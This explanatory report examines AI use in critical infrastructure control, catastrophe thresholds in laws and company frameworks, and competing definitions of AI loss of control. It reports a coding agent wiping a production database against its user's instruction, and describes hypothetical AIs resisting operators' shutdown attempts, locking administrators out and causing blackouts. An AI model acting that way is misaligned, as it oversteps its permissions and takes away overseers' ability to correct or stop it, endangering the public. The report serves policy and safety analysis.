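# Non-existential catastrophes from poorly controlled AI in critical infrastructure

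## How critical infrastructure is controlled and where AI is used

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose disruption would seriously harm the public, such as power, water, transport, communications, health care and finance. The US government counts sixteen such sectors, including dams, chemical plants and food supply. Companies and public bodies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in many of them, for jobs ranging from searching manuals to moving valves. If that AI fails, or if somebody uses AI to attack these systems, the result could be a disaster that kills many people or costs billions, but that humanity recovers from. The danger of each use depends largely on what the AI can do to equipment without a person's approval and how long people have to catch a mistake.

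Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and operate physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. NIST's *SP 800-82r3*, the 2023 guide to OT security from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places OT in all sixteen US critical infrastructure sectors. Staff can usually restart a malfunctioning office computer, but NIST notes that restarting OT in a plant is rarely acceptable, because many processes run continuously and an unplanned stop is itself a failure. OT is often used for process control, which keeps a physical quantity such as pressure, voltage or chemical dose within limits by measuring it and adjusting equipment.

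### A control loop, step by step

In a water tank that should stay filled to two metres, for example, a sensor measures the level and sends the reading to a controller, a small dedicated computer. The controller compares the reading with its stored target, known as the set point. If the reading is 1.8 metres, the tank is 20 centimetres short. The controller's algorithm turns that gap into a command, and a motor on the inlet valve carries it out. Water flows in, the sensor measures again, and the next command is smaller.

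The usual algorithm, PID control, computes the valve opening *u* from the gap *e* like this:

*u* = K₁ · *e* + K₂ · (the sum of *e* over time) + K₃ · (the rate at which *e* is changing)

The first term responds to the present gap. The second grows if a gap persists, as with a slow leak, and the third damps the response when the level is moving fast. Engineers choose and test the three constants, after which anyone can calculate what the valve will do for a given series of readings. A controller that has learned its behaviour from data is much harder to predict in this way.

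NIST calls this arrangement a closed loop because the output feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the equipment follows fixed settings regardless of the output, and in manual mode, people control it completely. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes, and engineers often nest them so that one loop produces the set point for another.

An operator watches the tank on a display and can change the set point there. An alarm sounds if the level goes too high. Suppose the valve sticks open and the tank gains ten litres a second more than it loses. The tank's floor is ten square metres, so the level climbs one millimetre a second. An alarm at 2.5 metres sounds after a little over eight minutes. The operator then has five minutes to fix the problem by hand before the level reaches 2.8 metres and a separate safety system closes a second valve.

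If a tank's level sensor freezes at 1.8 metres, the controller keeps opening the valve, the display shows a tank that is slightly low, and an alarm that relies on the same reading does not sound. For this reason, a safety system normally has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it acts only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. NIST describes the traditional design as physically and logically separate from the rest of the plant. Some newer products let the safety and control systems communicate, or put both in one device. It therefore matters in any deployment whether an AI system can reach the safety system as well as the ordinary controls.

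"AI" in this setting covers two different technologies. Predictive models, which learn patterns from sensor data, mostly run close to the equipment. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly run in the business network and work on documents and exported data. This division comes from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with agencies from six other countries. Either technology can be given limited or extensive authority.

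### Advising an operator

At the lowest level of authority, the AI makes suggestions and a person decides whether to act on them. It might alert the tank's operator to an odd-looking reading, or find the manual page on stuck valves. The operator can stop a wrong suggestion by ignoring it, and has as much time to judge it as the decision allows.

The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California uses a generative AI tool to search technical documents. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), announced the installation in November 2024, and World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024) described the tool as reportedly the first generative AI on site at a US nuclear plant. As of April 2025 it did nothing else, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used* (2025). PG&E told reporters that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year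 looking through records and procedures. According to eWeek, the company described the tool as a "copilot" rather than a "decision-maker". Executives at PG&E and the vendor, Atomic Canyon, told Utility Dive that the software could eventually play a more direct role in plant operations.

Grid operators have gone further with language models. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's grid, began a pilot in July 2025, according to Smart Energy International's *California ISO pilots OATI's generative AI platform purpose-built for the energy industry* (2025). The tool checks requests to take power lines and generators out of service for maintenance. CAISO managers Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan wrote in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* that its suggestions would stay advisory and operators would make the final decision.

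The pilot is now in routine use, at least by the vendor's account. In *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, a report on a 2026 conference panel, Khuhro, an executive at the vendor OATI, describes a live system that reviews more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Khuhro attributes the figures to CAISO's speaker on the panel. Some of the system's components are AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps. They start work without a prompt when events trigger them, but they still only analyse, monitor and advise.

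People have a good deal of time to catch an error here, because requests pass through several stages of review that begin 90 to 120 days ahead, although a next-day request leaves only hours. The more likely problem is that the tool fails to flag a bad request and a busy reviewer lets it through. CAISO receives over 700 new requests a day across its western footprint and spends roughly 40 hours of staff time on them, or about three and a half minutes each. Reviewers have final authority, but so little time per request makes it a weaker safeguard.

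Operators in live control rooms have even less time. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from NLR, a US national laboratory developing a language-model assistant for grid operators, puts an alarm flood at 1,000 alarms an hour. That is one every 3.6 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to check advice.

### Forecasting and scheduling

A forecast often has more influence than advice because other systems act on it. For the tank, the AI would predict tomorrow's water use, and the pumps would run overnight to match. A scheduler can overrule the forecast before the schedule takes effect, typically hours or a day ahead. After that, the control room has to notice that demand is departing from the plan and call on reserves. A bad forecast is hard to catch early because, until the day arrives, operators can compare it only with another forecast.

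Many utilities already use AI routinely. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, lists outage modelling, facility inspections and customer service among the uses. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, adds demand forecasting and deciding which equipment to maintain first. The South Carolina utility Santee Cooper has partnered with Google in what a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* calls a shift toward AI-driven forecasting, though the partnership doesn't establish that the utility uses it routinely. Khuhro describes CAISO's work on AI forecasts of spare generating capacity as early, with staff testing the models against classical methods before drawing conclusions.

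How much authority a forecast or a checked request has depends on how it is connected to the systems that act on it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan note that CAISO could technically let every maintenance request go straight to downstream systems, but it keeps people in between because incomplete or wrong data can cause problems on the live grid.

### Changing set points

At the next level up, the AI changes the target and the ordinary controller moves the process to it. For example, the AI might raise the tank's set point from 2.0 metres to 2.4. Engineers can prevent the worst errors by programming the controller to reject any target above, say, 2.5 metres. A person can correct a target within the limits only in the time the process takes to reach it. If the level rises one millimetre a second, the tank reaches 2.4 metres in under seven minutes. Limits also don't prevent targets that are allowed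 but badly timed, such as a low level just before the morning peak.

Data-centre cooling is the best-known early case. In August 2018, Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced that an AI system was directly adjusting the cooling in several Google data centres. An earlier version had only recommended settings to staff. Every five minutes, the system took in sensor readings and picked the settings that its model predicted would use the least energy within safety constraints. The local control system checked each instruction before applying it, and operators could switch from AI control to conventional automatic rules at any time. This account is Google's description of its own product, but Google also operated the data centres and was putting its own servers at risk.

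### Running a loop directly

Here the AI replaces the controller and moves the valve itself. People can switch it off, but they learn of a mistake only after it has begun to affect the process. CISA and its partners warn that in such cases problems can escalate before operators notice them.

ENEOS Materials, a synthetic-rubber company in Japan, has run a plant this way since 2022. The AI, from the automation firm Yokogawa, uses reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error to increase a score. It controls a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Two valves have to move together to hold the liquid level steady and make the most of waste heat. Conventional automatic control could not do this, so operators used to adjust the valves by hand.

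The companies gave the algorithm more control in stages. It first trained on a simulator. It then acted as an adviser, with operators typing its proposed valve settings into the control system. Next, it controlled the valves directly for 35 days in January and February 2022, and again from April, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials announced its formal adoption in March 2023, after almost a year of operation through outdoor temperature swings of about 40°C (Yokogawa, 2023). They reported no problems and a 40% cut in steam use. They also called it the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant, a claim based on a research firm's search of public sources. The steam saving is relative to manual control, so it does not show how the AI would compare with a good conventional controller on an easier column.

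Plant staff describe the system in more detail in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story on the vendor's website. The AI holds the level within 5% of its target and is now a normal part of operations. Staff said they were not worried about safety because the plant has safety instrumentation and they can stop the AI and return to the normal control system. During the 35-day test, though, operators phoned a manager several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of and this made them nervous.

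Those calls show a limit on the operators' ability to stop a wrong action. They had a working off switch, but they could not easily tell a clever move from a bad one, and they wanted permission before switching the AI off. The fallback is also limited, because the conventional system could never run these two valves on its own, so returning to it presumably means relying on skilled operators. ENEOS Materials has named the retirement of experienced staff as a reason to want the AI.

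### Writing or deploying the plant's software

An AI system that writes the controller's program indirectly has all of the powers above. It could change how the tank's valve responds or the level at which the alarm sounds. If engineers review and test the code before loading it, they can take weeks to check it and can stop an error before it takes effect. Once the code is running, a fault may go unnoticed until a particular situation triggers it, and people may then have very little time to react. An AI that could also load its own code would bypass the review. Many controllers have a physical key switch that can block program changes, and NIST advises plants to keep it in the "Run" position except while someone is programming the device.

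AI that drafts industrial automation code is already a commercial product. Siemens and Microsoft announced an assistant for this in October 2023 and named the car-parts maker Schaeffler as an early user. The assistant writes code when an engineer asks for it, and errors in a parts factory are less dangerous than errors in a waterworks. CISA and its partners also give advice for cases where AI is "actively updating control logic" in a running plant. They expect more devices with AI that can modify control, but they don't name a plant where this happens.

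### How far adoption has gone

On the public record, most AI in infrastructure advises or forecasts, and direct control is rare enough that vendors advertise each case. Several observers think this is changing. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) writes that operators of factories, grids and data centres are moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop, and that some are exploring agents at battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for operational technology, and does not say how many firms are involved. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) also expect people to have fewer chances to intervene in real time. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage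 grid operations and support operators in real time. These are development projects and not yet evidence of routine use.

Better figures may come from regulators. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission moved to make the state's utilities report on their AI twice a year, one of the first such requirements in the country, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The regulators said they were concerned that growing use of AI to manage utilities creates new risks for critical infrastructure (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why, so the early reports may list uses of AI but reveal little about errors.

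## What separates a catastrophe from an existential catastrophe

People use the word "catastrophic" for disasters of very different sizes. A California law applies it to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" to mean human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's chance of a good future. A disaster at a chemical plant could meet the California definition without coming close to being existential. Whether a catastrophe is existential depends mostly on whether humanity can recover, and much less on how many people die.

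### Existential and global catastrophes

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Toby Ord, another philosopher, defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes it more simply as a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. Extinction is the paper's most obvious example, but it also includes a permanent dystopia, in which billions of people might still be alive.

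Under these definitions, an enormous death toll does not by itself make a catastrophe existential. Hendrycks and colleagues put the Black Death's death toll at 200 million, which they equate to four billion deaths today. It was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered.

In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković used the title phrase for disasters that are worldwide but survivable. They suggested that a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion would be too small to qualify, and that one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion would be large enough. They drew no sharp line between the two.

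### Three endpoints and the recovery test

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide existential catastrophe into three possible endpoints:

- **Human extinction:** no living members of *Homo sapiens* remain. A disaster that killed billions but left survivors would fall short of this.
- **Irreversible civilisational collapse:** people may survive, but they permanently lose the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilisation.
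- **Permanent human disempowerment:** people may be numerous and prosperous, but they have lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with every realistic way of regaining it.

On this account, a civilisation-scale disaster is non-existential if humans survive and keep, or can restore, enough civilisational capacity and influence over the future. A society that rebuilt with different institutions or technology from today's would still count as having recovered.

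The third endpoint, disempowerment, is easy to apply too widely because it most resembles ordinary automation. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people delegate decisions all the time while keeping ways to change the rules or take the authority back. To count as disempowerment in this sense, a loss of control must be permanent and extensive enough to curtail humanity's future. Letting an AI move two valves at a rubber plant does not meet that standard, and neither does a city losing control of its water system for a week.

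Some simple probability shows how much the recovery test matters. Let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids all three endpoints, given that a civilisation-scale catastrophe has happened. Then:

P(existential outcome and catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*)

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is 10% and *Q* is 99%, which leaves a 1% chance that an existential outcome accompanies the catastrophe. The chance of both is then 0.1%. Evidence that AI could black out a continent would raise the 10% but have little bearing on the 1%. Sienicki and Sienicki add a separate term for existential outcomes that involve no such catastrophe, such as gradual disempowerment. An estimate based only on catastrophes omits that term.

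*Q* is also hard to calculate from the probabilities of the separate endpoints. Suppose the chance of avoiding each endpoint is 90%. Multiplying the three chances gives about 73%, but that is right only if the endpoints are independent. The chance of avoiding all three would be 90% if they always happened together, and 70% if no two could happen together. The same collapse might well destroy both capacity and influence, so there is no good reason to assume independence.

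The test is hard to apply in practice because nobody can observe permanence while a disaster is unfolding. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable. They also set no numerical threshold for "sufficient" capacity, so each analyst must specify which functions matter and what would count as restoring them. Two careful analysts could therefore agree about the damage but disagree about whether it was existential. Still, the test sensibly requires anyone who calls a disaster existential to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

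### The lower thresholds

Lawmakers and companies need thresholds that they can apply to particular AI systems, and they have set them well below existential catastrophe. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, meaning one of the largest general-purpose AI models, will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have behaved in one of several ways listed in the law.

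An earlier version of California's bill set the threshold at more than 100 people instead of 50, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York made a similar change. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally dealt with "critical harm", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) summarised as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same figures and list of conduct as California's law. The California text gives no reason for choosing 50, and the number looks more like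 a result of negotiation than of a theory about when a disaster becomes catastrophic.

OpenAI uses two thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law and European rules, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. The company's own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers "severe harm", which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says there that it deliberately set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

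The higher bar may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the policy after its Astra model came close to a critical level of hacking ability. The policy was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level. The levels describe what a model can do, so a model can reach "Critical" without having harmed anyone.

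Researchers sometimes set a much higher threshold for catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths and severe disruption of the global social and political order as examples of catastrophic harm, and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk.

| Definition | Term | People | Cost | Other conditions |
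|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | One incident; listed conduct by a frontier model |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic risk | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property damage or losses | One incident |
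| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None |
| Chin | Catastrophic risk | Several million killed | No figure | Severe global disruption also counts |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Global catastrophic risk | 10 million killed is enough; 10,000 is not | $10 trillion is enough; $10 billion is not | Vague in between |
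| Sienicki and Sienicki | Existential catastrophe | No figure | No figure | Extinction, or permanent loss of capacity or influence |

Bostrom and Ćirković's figure of 10 million people is 200,000 times California's figure of 50, a difference of about five orders of magnitude. The dollar figures differ by four orders of magnitude. A statement that AI poses "catastrophic risk" therefore conveys very little unless the speaker says whose definition they are using.

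Small differences in wording matter too. California and New York count serious injuries, while OpenAI's legal framework mentions only deaths. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the Aum Shinrikyo cult's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800. On those figures, an attack of that size would exceed California's casualty threshold more than a hundred times over, but its 13 deaths alone would fall well short of 50. The attack might also count as "severe harm" under OpenAI's stricter policy, which includes grave injuries.

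### Deaths, cost, duration and reversibility

The thresholds differ partly because "catastrophic" covers four properties that can vary separately: deaths, cost, how long the disruption lasts, and whether people can restore what they lost. Lawmakers count the first two. Chin notes that earlier researchers listed severity, timeframe and reversibility as separate dimensions of harm.

Definitions that accept either deaths or money imply an exchange rate between the two. SB 53's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion imply $20 million a person. Bostrom and Ćirković's bounds imply $1 million a death. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" implies around $100 million a person, if its thresholds are taken as 2,000 people and $200 billion. The rate matters particularly for infrastructure, because a power cut can be very expensive but kill few people. Bostrom and Ćirković's bounds give the economic damage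 from such a disaster more weight, relative to its deaths, than OpenAI's definition does.

Duration and reversibility are especially easy to confuse. Engineers can end a month-long power outage, but the deaths from an explosion that lasts seconds are permanent. Neither property is a criterion in the state laws. OpenAI considers both when deciding which AI abilities to track most closely, requiring that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". A sudden disaster that people could fully repair therefore still qualifies. An existential catastrophe, by contrast, must be irreversible, whether it happens quickly or slowly.

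### Four hard cases

The cases below are invented, and so are their figures.

If a ten-hour national blackout stopped all production in a country of 50 million people that produces $1.5 trillion a year, and nobody made any of it up later, the loss would be about $1.7 billion. That is above the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, but the law counts damage to or loss of property, and it isn't clear that missed sales are property. The law does exclude falls in the value of shares. One death per million residents would make 50 deaths, one short of the number the law requires. Whether the blackout was legally catastrophic would therefore be open to dispute, even if it was the country's worst in decades. OpenAI's definition of "severe harm" uses a broader measure, economic damage, but its threshold is at least a hundred times higher, so the blackout would not qualify.

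Now suppose that 10 million people in the same country lose power for a month. Lost production could reach $25 billion. If failing water supplies, heating and hospitals caused one extra death for every 5,000 residents, 2,000 people would die. That is 40 times the number of people in California's threshold. The deaths would also qualify as "severe harm", though the financial losses would not. The longer duration makes this a clear catastrophe rather than a borderline case, but it is not existential, because the region can recover as long as the rest of the country can send crews, fuel and spare parts.

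A plant accident that kills sixty people exceeds California's threshold by ten deaths but falls far below every higher threshold in the table. It also fits badly with OpenAI's approach, which tracks an ability most closely only if the harm is "net new", meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI. Plants had fatal accidents long before AI. The deaths are permanent, but the surrounding society can go on and rebuild the plant.

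**A permanently contaminated region.** Suppose a release makes 2,000 square kilometres permanently uninhabitable. Everyone gets out alive, but the owners lose 40,000 homes worth $200,000 each, or $8 billion in total. The loss is well above California's figure for property and just below the $10 billion that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too small for a global catastrophe. Of the four cases, this one does the most permanent damage to a place. But humanity loses only about one part in 75,000 of the Earth's land, and a permanent loss is existential only when it is a loss of humanity's own prospects.

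That last case shows that whether a disaster is recoverable depends on who has to recover. A town may never recover from a disaster that its country recovers from within a year. Regions can also get outside help, but humanity as a whole cannot, which is one reason to be careful about extrapolating from regional recoveries to a worldwide disaster.

### Does SB 53 cover a fatal error by a plant-control model?

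SB 53 would not treat an accident caused by an ordinary plant-control model as an AI catastrophe, even if the model's error killed sixty people. The law applies to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers train foundation models on broad data to produce general output and handle many different tasks. A controller that has learned to run one distillation column is not general, and its training uses far less computation. Industrial-safety law would still apply to the plant.

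Even if a frontier model replaced the controller, the law would cover the case only if the model also did one of the following: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evaded the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or did something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

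Suppose a frontier model has permission to run a plant, misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve. It has not evaded anyone's control, because it was allowed to open valves. The mistake also does not look like murder, which generally requires intent or extreme recklessness. A human operator who made the same mistake might be charged with manslaughter, which is not on the list. If the model also blocked the operators' attempts to stop it and kept going, that would be much closer to evading a user's control.

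Some deliberate attacks also fall outside the definition. The item on cyberattacks requires that the model act with no meaningful human oversight. If a person used a frontier model to attack a waterworks and supervised it closely, the attack would not seem to meet that condition, however many people it killed.

SB 53 has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which requires much less harm. It includes any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, and developers must report such incidents to the state. The law doesn't define loss of control, but OpenAI defines it as people being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under that definition, the misread sensor would still not count if the operators could have switched the model off, even if they noticed the error too late.

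For infrastructure, the list of conduct and the limit to frontier models therefore exclude more than the threshold of 50 does. Lowering the threshold to ten would add no accidents caused by ordinary plant controllers. Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must consider each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but the law does not require it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

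## What counts as an AI control failure

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and definitions from elsewhere differ on whether people have lost control of an AI system that disobeys them once and then stops when they tell it to. This matters in an emergency. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

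### Three definitions and a deleted database

The European Union has one of the broader definitions. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and OpenAI uses nearly the same words. Losing any one of the three abilities is enough, and the definition sets no minimum duration. The European Commission released the Code in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to following the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

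The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets a much higher bar. It requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". The January 2025 edition required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) pointed out in a report for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research that this left it unclear whether a scenario counted if people could regain control with great effort; the 2026 wording includes such scenarios.

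RAND's definition of loss of control, from Somani and colleagues, concerns oversight more than recovery. It covers situations in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

Stix and colleagues compare the EU definition with the 2025 Safety Report's by applying both to a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent wiped an entire production database after its user had told it not to change anything. A literal reading of the EU Code covers the case because the user could not reliably direct the agent. The Safety Report's definition excludes it because regaining control was simple, and the 2026 wording excludes it too. RAND's definition might cover it, since oversight plainly failed to constrain the agent, but whether the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" depends on what the data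 was for.

Stix and colleagues doubt that the EU's drafters meant to include such cases. Their best argument is that the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one deleted database does not. This is persuasive as a reading of the Code, but it oddly implies that an agent ignoring an instruction might count as a loss of control at a power company but not at a small company, even though the agent has escaped direction to the same degree in both cases.

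A definition based on recovery has a different problem, especially for infrastructure, because it excludes a fatal mistake with a valve if an operator can easily switch the AI off afterwards. The Safety Report treats such errors separately, as reliability failures, and notes that an AI agent's failures can cause harm without anyone having a chance to intervene. Some of the worst infrastructure accidents could therefore happen without any loss of control in the strict sense.

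People can also lose control gradually, by becoming so dependent on AI that they can no longer do without it. The Safety Report calls this passive loss of control and leaves it out of its chapter on loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes it, and keeps the older phrase about having no clear path to regaining control. An example might be a plant whose skilled operators have all retired, so that the AI can be switched off but nobody can run the process afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can also lose control without the AI gaining it. If an AI threw a grid's schedules into confusion, for instance, neither people nor the AI would be in control. The same paper criticizes most work on loss of control for never explaining what control is.

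Another definition, in a US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes any AI that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming, which would cover many ordinary bugs. The phrase also has older meanings in some industries now adopting AI. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, and in the nuclear industry either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

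The choice of definition changes what the evidence appears to show. Loss of control has already happened if the EU Code's definition is read literally. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, though it recommends that governments keep monitoring the abilities that could lead to them.

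### Apollo Research's three bands

Stix and colleagues found no agreed definition of loss of control, so they looked at the outcomes that researchers describe. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and picked out passages that explained in some detail how AI could cause a particular outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one of four definitions, including the EU's and the 2025 Safety Report's. Only 12 of the 40 were concrete enough to estimate a cost. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve engineered pandemics and two involve disruption of critical infrastructure. The others are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

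The team divided events into three bands. A "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience, costs less than about $1.4 billion and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible; the main example is human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded, including both infrastructure scenarios, and the four extinction scenarios are Strict. The scheme leaves out human disempowerment, one of the existential endpoints, because its effects are so uncertain.

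Both infrastructure scenarios come from a 2025 blog post by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux. In one, AI systems that manage electricity cause increasingly long blackouts. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the US and EU would go unmet for three months, and that each missing megawatt-hour would cost the economy $10,000 to $15,000. These assumptions give a loss of between $0.82 trillion (82 million megawatt-hours at $10,000 each) and $3.69 trillion (246 million at $15,000), with a midpoint of about $2.26 trillion.

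In the other scenario, a security AI locks administrators out of their own systems, which severely slows hospitals and ports. The team put the cost at $13.3 trillion, but this estimate is much less reliable. It is the midpoint between $1.28 trillion and $25.4 trillion, which the team calculated by supposing that Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria had struck the whole United States. Maria did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's annual economic output, so the upper figure is 87% of US annual output. But a lockout would do little of the damage to buildings and power lines that a hurricane does.

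Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) give an example of a more usable scenario in *Dark Speculation*. The US government's terrorism insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary bombing, and specifies the time, street corner and wind direction. *Dark Speculation* proposes that teams write AI scenarios with comparable detail about causes and countermeasures, and that independent underwriters estimate the losses. The security-AI scenario has no such detail, so Stix and colleagues had to choose the location and historical comparison themselves.

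### How the scale works

The $1.4 billion threshold comes from the 2011 Strategic National Risk Assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and other agencies decided how costly an event must be to matter nationally. They set the threshold at $100 million in direct losses for earthquakes, floods, hurricanes, wildfires and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues took the highest threshold, $1 billion, and adjusted it for inflation.

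To plot events of very different sizes on one chart, they converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is $550 trillion, roughly their estimate of the cost of human extinction, and its base-10 logarithm is 14.74. A cost of $1.4 billion has a logarithm of 9.15, which is 62% of 14.74, so it scores 62. A cost of $10 billion has a logarithm of 10 and scores 68. Each tenfold increase in cost adds just under seven points.

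| Event or threshold | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, adjusted for inflation | $140 million | 55 |
| SB 53's property-damage threshold | $1 billion | 61 |
| Lower limit of Bounded loss of control | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| A $10 billion disaster | $10 billion | 68 |
| Blackout scenario | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Security-AI scenario | $13.3 trillion | 89 |
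| Top of the scale | $550 trillion | 100 |

Because the scale is logarithmic, an event that scores 62 causes about 1/390,000 of the loss assigned to extinction, at the top of the scale. The score is easy to misread as more than half of that loss.

A more serious problem is that the chart uses the same cost estimate for both axes, so every scenario falls on the diagonal. The vertical axis is supposed to show severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and the horizontal axis is supposed to show persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the AI and the harm it has started. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence are not always equivalent, but believe that they are close enough for these 12 scenarios, few of which include much information about persistence.

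The chart therefore cannot show a severe but brief event. If an AI error caused an explosion that did $2 billion of damage, and operators stopped the AI within a minute, the event would score 63 for both severity and persistence, even though its persistence was close to zero. Conversely, an AI that stayed in a utility's computers for two years, did little harm and cost $50 million to remove would score only 52 on both axes. Infrastructure planners need to distinguish these events because emergency crews handle the first, while the second requires a long search through computer systems.

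The lower threshold is also a poor fit for infrastructure. An AI failure that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would be a Deviation, although a cyberattack that did the same damage would have been a national-level event to DHS in 2011. Property damage of $1.2 billion would exceed California's threshold for catastrophe but still be a Deviation. However, Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the report, calls the bands approximate and not "numerically sharp".

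Deaths are even harder to account for. The extinction figure is the average of two estimates, one of which values a human life at $50,000. At that value, sixty deaths at a chemical plant would add $3 million to the cost of the accident, and 28,000 people would have to die for the cost of deaths to reach $1.4 billion. Stix and colleagues suggest later work could measure severity by effects on health or wellbeing instead, which seems right for disasters that kill people without destroying much property.

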